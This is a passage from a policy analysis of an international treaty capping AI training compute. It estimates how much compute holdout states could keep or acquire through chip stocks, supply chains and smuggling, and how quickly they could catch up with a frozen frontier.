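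Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips would remain untraced. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, evidently measured in H100e, to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100e could carry out six 100-day runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, or about 3,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the untraced chips are probably used for ordinary commercial work in countries that might join a treaty, so a million is closer to an upper limit on how many could escape a register than to an estimate of how many would. But Epoch AI's lowest estimate for smuggled chips alone is almost 300,000 H100e.

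Errors matter much less in judging a single known site. If Horinger's true capacity were 1.5 times higher or lower than the estimate, it would need 27 or 61 days, instead of 41, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could still break that cap within a few months. A register of individual clusters, which inspectors can check one at a time, would therefore be more useful to a treaty than a better estimate of the world total.

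Inspectors also have to know that a cluster exists. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes unreliable for facilities below roughly 10,000 H100e, although that figure rests on a single analysis. A facility of that size could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days or 10²⁶ in a year, so sites that inspectors might miss could exceed caps of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but not a cap of 5 × 10²⁶.

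## Would the holdouts' share grow or shrink after a treaty?

A holdout that could neither buy nor make AI chips would have a smaller share of the world's compute each year, but it could still have enough chips for many years to break most of the proposed caps. A holdout with a steady supplier could keep adding chips. China would be the hardest country to cut off because it makes its own chips, although its output depends heavily on foreign memory.

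### The forecast without a treaty

Without a treaty, compute will probably grow quickly in every region. *Europe 2031* forecasts that the world's AI compute will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The forecast is based on a projection by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but is lower because chip factories cannot expand fast enough to meet that projection. It has growth slowing from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031.

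| Region | Share in 2031 | Gigawatts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | About 250 | What remains after subtracting the other regions |
| China | About 15% | About 55 | Forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project |
| Rest of the world | About 11% | About 40 | Announced projects in countries such as the UAE, India and Brazil |
| Europe | Just over 5% | About 21 | A list of existing and announced data centers |

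The American share is the least direct estimate, since any error in the other three changes it. Europe 2031 also warns that companies may never build some of the announced European sites.

Europe and the rest of the world together have 16% in this forecast, close to the 18% that customs data show for countries outside the United States and China today. But 16% of the forecast 370 gigawatts is about 60 gigawatts, twice the whole world's capacity at the start of 2026. A treaty between the United States and China alone could cover a steady share of compute even as the amount outside it grew many times over.

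The forecast measures electrical power, which overstates China's share of compute because Chinese hardware is less efficient. If that efficiency gap stayed the same, 15% of the gigawatts would be about 7% of the H100e.

### A yearly balance

The compute in a holdout changes each year according to a simple balance:

chips at the end of the year = chips at the start × (1 − loss rate) + chips bought + chips made + chips moved in

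The loss rate is the fraction of chips that fail or become useless in a year. A treaty can reduce the three additions, but losses depend on how long chips last.

### How long AI chips last

The highest estimate of the failure rate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this record to set the yearly loss of compute at 30%. That rate is probably too high for modern chips, because the GPUs that replaced Titan's failed ones lasted considerably longer.

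A Meta study of its Llama AI model found that 9% of chips failed per year, according to SpaceDaily. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyzed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI system, and projected that bigger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures. The 5–20% figure is not a yearly loss rate, because a chip may keep working after an error.

Some chips stay in use for much longer. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) say Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. According to Goedecke, a blogger, the head of Amazon Web Services said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia A100s, which date from 2020. Neither claim shows how many chips failed and had to be replaced.

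A working chip can also become obsolete. Before ChatGPT, cloud companies typically assumed chips and servers would last about six years, the South China Morning Post reports. Skeptics such as the investor Michael Burry now say an AI chip realistically lasts two or three years. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last known near-frontier model trained on it. For the five most recent designs no longer used this way, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.

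Obsolescence matters much less to a holdout that has lost its suppliers. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when a data center has limited power, an old chip can become uneconomic because a new one would earn several times as much from the same electricity. A holdout that can't get new chips cannot make that switch. Epoch AI's figure of 3.9 years also reflects a period in which training runs grew quickly. A cap would stop that growth in the participating countries, and an old chip that still worked would be just as useful for exceeding a fixed number of FLOP. The loss rate for a cut-off holdout is therefore probably closer to Meta's 9% than to Titan's 30%, although a lack of spare parts could raise it.

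### A holdout with a supplier and one without

Suppose a holdout has 1 million H100e when a treaty takes effect. In one case it gets no new chips. In the other it buys 500,000 H100e a year, which would cost about $15 billion at the 2025 price of an H100.

| Years after the treaty | No new chips, 9% loss | No new chips, 30% loss | 500,000 a year, 9% loss | 500,000 a year, 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
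| 1 | 0.91 million | 0.70 million | 1.41 million | 1.20 million |
| 3 | 0.75 million | 0.34 million | 2.12 million | 1.44 million |
| 5 | 0.62 million | 0.17 million | 2.71 million | 1.55 million |
| 10 | 0.39 million | 0.03 million | 3.78 million | 1.65 million |

If purchases stay constant, the stock approaches yearly purchases divided by the loss rate, or 5.6 million H100e at a 9% loss rate and 1.7 million at 30%.

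Chip failures alone would take years to shrink a holdout's stock enough to protect a cap. At a loss rate of 9% a year, the cut-off holdout would need about 19 years to fall below 165,000 H100e, the number needed for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. At 30%, it would need five years. Falling below the 330 H100e that could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than 20 years even at the higher rate. These figures assume a constant rate, but chips may fail faster as they age.

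The holdout's share also depends on how much compute the parties add. Suppose the parties start with 44 million H100e and the holdout has 2.2% of the total. If the parties' stock grows tenfold in five years, the share of the holdout that keeps buying falls to 0.6%, even though it has nearly three times as many chips as before. If the parties only replace their broken chips, its share rises to 5.8%. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made each year, to keep parties from stockpiling chips before withdrawing. Such a limit would make coverage fall faster if holdouts had another source of chips.

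### Can the parties cut off the supply?

In a post about countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI argues that the parties could cut off holdouts' supply of AI chips. Few companies and countries can design or make these chips, so MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. MIRI expects the agreement to eventually cover a large majority of the relevant hardware, because existing chips elsewhere would break or become outdated and the parties would track every new one.

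The draft treaty's export rules follow this argument. Requests to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country outside the treaty would normally be refused. Chip sales between parties would normally be approved, but equipment sales would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many years. They worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

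The table shows who controls each link. The time for a new plant comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the rest of the last column is based on Epoch AI's report on Huawei.

| Link | Main companies | States whose cooperation matters most | Progress toward a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American companies | United States | Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030 |
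| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | A new plant takes 3–5 years; China's SMIC will fit about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC through 2030 |
| Advanced lithography | ASML | Netherlands | China is unlikely to have its own machines before 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | China's CXMT is expanding quickly but meets only part of Huawei's needs |
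| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Chinese companies already have decades of experience with simpler packaging |

Making a leading chip requires every one of these links, so a holdout without a chip industry could not start one for at least several years if either Taiwan or the Netherlands refused to supply it. Finished chips are harder to control because any country that has them can resell them. Holdouts might also use ordinary graphics processors, including those in gaming consoles, which Fortune's analysts consider usable for some AI work. The draft would make this harder by restricting sales of other advanced chips to non-parties.

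Export controls on China show how much hardware can get through before and after a rule takes effect. In December 2024 the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of the memory to China in that time, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), which estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei also got more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC in violation of the controls.

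Allied governments have often moved more slowly than the United States. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands sometimes matched American controls six months late or not at all. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a US Senate committee in June that China was still buying enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment from both countries. He supports stricter export controls, but the purchases he describes would be just as serious a problem for a treaty.

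A shared list of forbidden destinations also depends on every supplier continuing to honor it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it difficult to design multilateral export controls that would still work if a member later decided to break them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" in which suppliers would withhold large quantities of advanced chips from any state that had not passed inspections. That would give a state a reason to accept inspections before receiving the chips, when the suppliers' influence is greatest.

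### China as the hard case

MIRI's argument is strongest if China joins the treaty, because China already has several million H100e and can design, make and package its own chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

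High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. If Huawei then relies on memory from two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100e a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

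The forecast depends on several assumptions about memory:

- CXMT increases the silicon wafers it uses for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.
- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more.
- XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.
- A finished chip appears five months after its memory enters production.

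The 1% figure leaves out chips with slower, ordinary memory, which China can also make. About 750,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use this memory. Together with the 240,000 that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, they amount to roughly 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Slow memory makes these chips much less useful for many tasks, and Huawei's published plans include no more of them after the current generation. But China could change those plans if it were cut off, so the figure could exceed 1%.

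Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about Huawei's factories. They wrote in September 2025 that processor production was no longer the limit, and that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had the memory. That would be about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, they expected it to make 250,000 to 300,000 chips, about 1% of Nvidia's compute. In both forecasts, memory is the bottleneck, so South Korea's cooperation would matter more than almost anything else.

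In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire deliberately assumed high production figures for Huawei: 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's compute would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Feith cites a lower estimate from IFP, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1–2% of American production.

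Smuggled memory would help Huawei but would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

The next table shows how these forecasts would change China's total each year. It starts with 4 million H100e in China at the end of 2026, the middle of the estimated range, and assumes that China makes 500,000 H100e in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. The imports in the last row follow a scenario by McGuire, shifted one year later.

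| Supply from abroad | China's stock at the end of 2028, 9% loss | China's stock at the end of 2028, 30% loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 million | 3.3 million |
| 1 million Nvidia H200s a year | 6.7 million | 5.0 million |
| 3 million H200s in 2027 and 4.5 million in 2028 | 12.0 million | 9.9 million |

Cutting off imports would roughly stop China's stock from growing for two years, but it probably wouldn't shrink it much. China's share of the world total would still fall below 5%, because Nvidia alone would sell nearly 100 million H100e in 2028 if its growth continued. With the largest imports, China would have two to three times as many chips as with none.

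Limits on Nvidia's production would make Huawei's output much larger by comparison. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level of 23 million H100e, Huawei's 1 million in 2028 would be 4% of it instead of 1%. If the parties had 40 million H100e and only replaced the 9% that failed each year, they would need 3.6 million new ones a year, and Huawei's output would be more than a quarter of that.

The effect could be much larger by 2030. In a rough, optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's memory production for AI chips grows 18-fold in four years, enough for Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is 12–18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, but three to five times what the parties would make if they only replaced broken chips. The scenario is less likely under a treaty that included Japan and the Netherlands, because CXMT still buys important equipment from Japanese suppliers.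 Parties that limited their own chip production without restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment would risk losing their lead in compute within a few years.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Europe 2031's projection that China's share will rise to 15%. Part of the difference comes from measuring gigawatts instead of H100e. The rest would have to come from imports, smuggling and Chinese chip designers other than Huawei.

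### Companies and projects that move

A cap would give companies a reason to move forbidden work to countries that had not joined. MIRI points out that treaty members could also collaborate secretly with non-members, for example by placing research there, which raises the risk of covert programs. It also warns that companies would lobby against joining because competitors outside the treaty, which would not have to pay for compliance, could undercut them.

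Moving chips would be difficult once the treaty was in force. Under the draft, parties would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and get approval from the treaty's technical body. The greater risk is that owners could legally move chips between the first serious negotiations and entry into force, much as Samsung rushed its memory to China. If owners moved 1% of a 40 million H100e stock to a holdout that began with 1 million, the holdout would have 1.4 million. If 9% of its chips failed each year, its stock would take about three and a half years to fall back to 1 million. But 400,000 H100e need roughly 340 megawatts for the hardware alone, so few holdouts could install them at short notice. The projects under way in the Gulf could eventually provide the space.

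Developers could also leave their chips behind and rent others in a holdout. MIRI's agreement would therefore forbid parties and their citizens from funding, hosting, equipping or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and pay for former AI developers to work on safer projects. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A group that small is easier to monitor, but it also means that a few people moving to a holdout could make a large difference to its program. MIRI would back these rules with sanctions and, in extreme cases, force.

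Holdouts would risk losing the compute they rent. The draft would at first let non-parties keep using chips in participating countries under supervision, but Scher and colleagues say parties could ban this entirely. China has the most to lose, because its companies may have rented more than 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2025. ByteDance, for example, trained its Seed models on an American company's cloud in the United States, according to Patel and colleagues. McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owns and operates, so Chinese developers could not simply bring these chips home.

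Losing all of it would have cut the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 from about 3 million H100e to 1.9 million, about the same drop as five years of failures at 9% a year. The parties could cut off this compute quickly only where they had authority over the data center or its owner.

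## How quickly could holdouts catch up with a frozen frontier?

A holdout with 1% of the world's AI compute could finish a training run as large as the biggest known one in under three months. Matching the best models would probably take several months to several years. The time depends mostly on whether the holdout can learn from the leading developers' work or has to rediscover it alone, and on whether it can still get new chips.

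### What a holdout needs besides one training run

The experiments that precede a final training run also need chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading AI company at full speed spends half of its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. On that split, a company with 1.7 million H100e, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would use about 850,000 to make models more capable, five times the number needed to complete the largest known training run in 100 days.

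A holdout also needs chips to run the finished model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls hurt a country's whole AI industry more than they hurt any single training run. The same would be true of a holdout under a treaty, which might train one forbidden model and still have too few chips to offer it to millions of people. But a government that wanted the model for cyberattacks or weapons research could manage with far fewer copies, so a chip shortage limits the economic benefits of cheating more than the danger.

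Holdouts also need skilled people, though this is a weak constraint for China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Few other possible holdouts have a comparable pool of talent.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models practice on. Sellers often offer the same products more widely and far more cheaply months later. If the frontier froze, a holdout could wait for those prices to fall, unless the treaty also stopped the sales.

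### How better algorithms shrink the task

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Pretraining is the long first phase of training.

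Estimates of about sixfold a year are based on models' scores on tests of ability, so they also include gains from better data and better training after the first phase. Estimates of 16- to 60-fold a year measure catch-up, meaning how much less compute a later developer needs to match a score that a leader has already reached. They include the benefits of imitation, so they are a poor guide to how fast a holdout would improve on its own. The two higher figures are less firmly established than the threefold one and are used here as scenarios.

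Suppose a developer spent a year creating a model with 10% of the world's compute, roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, and the frontier then froze. A holdout with 1% could repeat the work in a year once better algorithms had cut the required compute tenfold. At the rate of threefold a year, that would take log 10 ÷ log 3, or 2.1 years. If the holdout's chips were split equally among ten rival projects, each would need a hundredfold cut to do the same.

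| Yearly fall in the compute required | Wait with all chips in one project | Wait with chips split among ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The holdout would then need up to a year to do the work, although it could start during the first wait. The table assumes that the holdout keeps the same number of chips and that both developers spend the same share of their compute on research. If the original developer used half of its chips for customers and the holdout used none, the shortfall would be fivefold and the first wait would drop from 2.1 years to 1.5.

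A more important assumption is that algorithms would keep improving at the old pace. The threefold rate comes from years when well-funded companies were looking for better methods and many published their findings. A treaty that restricted research among its parties would remove much of that effort. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to 1.7-fold, every wait in the first row would double.

### How little compute many advances have needed

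Whether a holdout could keep up the pace alone depends partly on how much compute the research requires. Barnett, of MIRI, listed 36 pretraining advances used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each advance, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware used.

Many of the advances took very little compute. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, using one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 could repeat that work in about 32 hours at 35% utilization. Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these did need many chips for a short test.

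Barnett then asked which advances researchers could still have made under a limit on compute. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the advances, as would a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

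However, research increasingly needs more compute. Among advances that needed significant computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the median advance in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A holdout with 1% of the world's compute in mid-2026 had 320 times that many chips, so it could still run many such projects at once. Even the low cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would block fewer of them than it seems to, because the cap applies to each model and each project would spread its 10²⁴ FLOP over all its experiments.

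The study has gaps that make research appear to need less compute than it does. Barnett counted only reported experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and many later tests of whether a method worked at a larger scale. He also left out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all advances in training after the first phase. On the other hand, researchers with few chips might run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so the same advances may have been possible with less compute than their inventors used.

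The results therefore suggest that a holdout could make many advances with few chips, but they are not evidence that it could make them as quickly as the whole world did. A researcher can reproduce a method with little compute once it is known to work, but finding that method may have taken hundreds of failed experiments in dozens of laboratories.

### A model of catching up with a halted leader

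Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published *Agreements Have a Clock* in November 2026. It models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can do the engineering work of AI research, to 1, where it outperforms human scientists in every field. Three assumptions set the pace:

- Each country's compute doubles every six months.
- Research speeds up with the square root of the compute it uses, so four times the compute doubles the speed.
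- Better models help with research, which makes it ten times as productive at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for know-how that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. In a simplified version with a constant research speed, the time to catch a halted leader is:

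catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. The more the follower relies on diffusion, the longer it takes to catch up relative to the original lead. In the full model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, and the follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

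The 12 months are an input and not a finding. Gan took that figure and the six-month lag from judgments by the AI Futures Project, then chose the follower's research speed and the diffusion rate to fit them. The paper's results concern what changes the 12 months:

- Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.
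- If both countries pause while their compute keeps growing, a follower that starts cheating after a year catches up in 8.6 months. After two years it needs only 5.7.
- A follower with half the leader's compute and no help from diffusion catches up in 6 months.
- With as much compute as the leader, and still no diffusion, it catches up in 4.4 months rather than 12. This is less than the original six-month lag because the follower now has more compute than the leader had when it covered the same ground.

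Gan then asks whether two governments would keep to a 36-month pause. Each does better if both pause than if both race, but better still if it secretly advances while the other pauses. If inspections discover cheating, the other side resumes its own program. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. With these payoffs, cheating is no better than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%.

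As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. In the example, both countries remain willing to pay until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. An agreement that also commits both sides to equal safety research lasts until month 25.5. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement fails from the start unless monitoring is cheaper.

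The dates depend heavily on the chosen inputs. Gan says no evidence guides the value each government places on control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. In the main example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both governments comply and 40% if both race. The paper's simulation gives 2.3% for a three-year pause and 80% for a race. With those figures, the agreement is viable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

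The simulated risks also depend on the assumption that the danger ends once one country reaches the top of the scale. Under that assumption, a two-year mutual pause lowers the risk of catastrophe to about 7%. If the follower's program instead remains dangerous until it also reaches the top, the risk with the same pause is 79%.

### What carries over to a holdout

Gan's scenario of a halted leader and a racing follower fits a holdout fairly well. The treaty parties stop, the holdout continues, and know-how leaks from the parties to the holdout until the gap closes. The calibrated follower is also short of compute, since its own research achieves only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would. The 12-month figure therefore applies to a small holdout with excellent access to the leader's ideas.

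The agreement game does not apply to holdouts. A holdout has promised nothing, pays for no inspections and need not hide its program, so the dates when cooperation ends do not apply to it. The parties can still use the catch-up time to measure how long they have to respond by restarting their own research, cutting off supplies or negotiating. Gan also finds that a leader can keep its lead by using as little as about 0.9% of its compute for research. Parties could therefore stay ahead of a holdout with a small supervised program, though at that level they would have almost no time to respond by the end.

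A holdout's compute would keep growing only if it had a chip supplier. Gan gives a formula for a follower that gets nothing from diffusion, and it can be adapted to a holdout with a fixed stock of chips. The table shows how long such a holdout would need to make up a six-month lag.

| Holdout's compute compared with the leader's | Its compute doubles every six months | Its compute stays the same |
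|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Half | 6.0 months | 7.2 months |
| One tenth | 11.3 months | 16 months |
| One hundredth | 24 months | 51 months |

Gan assumes, without estimating the relationship, that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A hundredfold disadvantage in compute therefore slows a holdout only about tenfold. If research speed instead rose in direct proportion to compute, small holdouts would take much longer to catch up.

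### How compute gaps have become capability gaps

The rivalry between the United States and China is evidence of how a country with less compute keeps up. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cyber tasks and found that the best freely downloadable Chinese models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

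These figures compare released models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The American lead in AI capabilities is surprisingly small given the difference in chips. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, has said American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the ratio at about 16, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The observed lead is shorter, which IFP attributes mainly to distillation,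 or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months.

Saif Khan, a co-author of another IFP report, similarly told Hindustan Times that China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. His estimate may not be independent of IFP's. ChinaTalk argues the total benefit of following the United States is more than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies also gain from cheaper data, published ideas and theft.

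Distillation can work. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But that experiment does not show how much Chinese companies gain from American models in practice, and IFP has little evidence on this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says new defenses have cut the data collected by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

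IFP's figures imply that more chips and better algorithms have together advanced the frontier as if compute were growing about 13-fold a year. A holdout with no new chips could advance only through better algorithms. At the rate of threefold a year, it would take about 2.5 years to make up a 16-fold disadvantage, more than twice the 13-month lead.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a lead can be measured in two ways. The usual figure is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The other is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the frontier is frozen, only the forecast matters, and the seven-month figure cannot simply replace it.

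The distinction also affects whether the parties can risk stopping. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over rivals who do not, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. ChinaTalk replies that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. This is a good argument that a holdout would have trouble going beyond a frozen frontier, but a weaker argument that it would have trouble reaching one, because it could still learn from the frozen models unless the parties restricted access.

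A holdout could also start from a model that anyone can download. It would then have much less left to do than a developer starting from nothing. According to Epoch AI, the best of these models have been about four months behind the closed frontier on average since January 2026.

### Many years, or much less?

The case for a long wait depends on a small holdout having to work alone. A state that is two years behind, with a hundredth of the leader's compute, no new chips and no help from abroad, would need almost 11 years to reach the frozen frontier, according to an extension of the formula behind the previous table. Ingenuity would do little to shorten this. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect chip-poor developers to find better methods faster than rivals who can run more experiments.

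Complete isolation is unlikely, though. Epoch AI reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies soon built their own. Developers need much less trial and error when they already know that something is possible and roughly how it was done.

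AI systems that do research could shorten the time holdouts need to catch up. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast by the research organization METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

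There is mixed evidence that this is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests show its recent models improving faster than earlier ones, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues warn that limited compute and diminishing returns could prevent a speedup even if AI did all the research.

A shortage of compute would affect a holdout more than a leader, since AI systems doing research need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. The main exception would be a holdout that obtained the frozen frontier model, by theft or because its weights were public, and used it to do research. In Gan's calibration, the model would make the research of a follower six months behind about 14% more productive if the leader stopped at the bottom of the capability scale, and about five times as productive if the leader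 stopped at the top.

An early freeze therefore gives the parties more time as well as a less dangerous frontier. Most of these estimates are consistent with China, which has several million H100e and many skilled researchers, catching up in roughly six months to two and a half years. A small state with few researchers would probably need several years if the parties kept their models and chips away from it. Access to a leading model could cut that to a year or two, but no one has measured how fast a developer with so little compute can advance.
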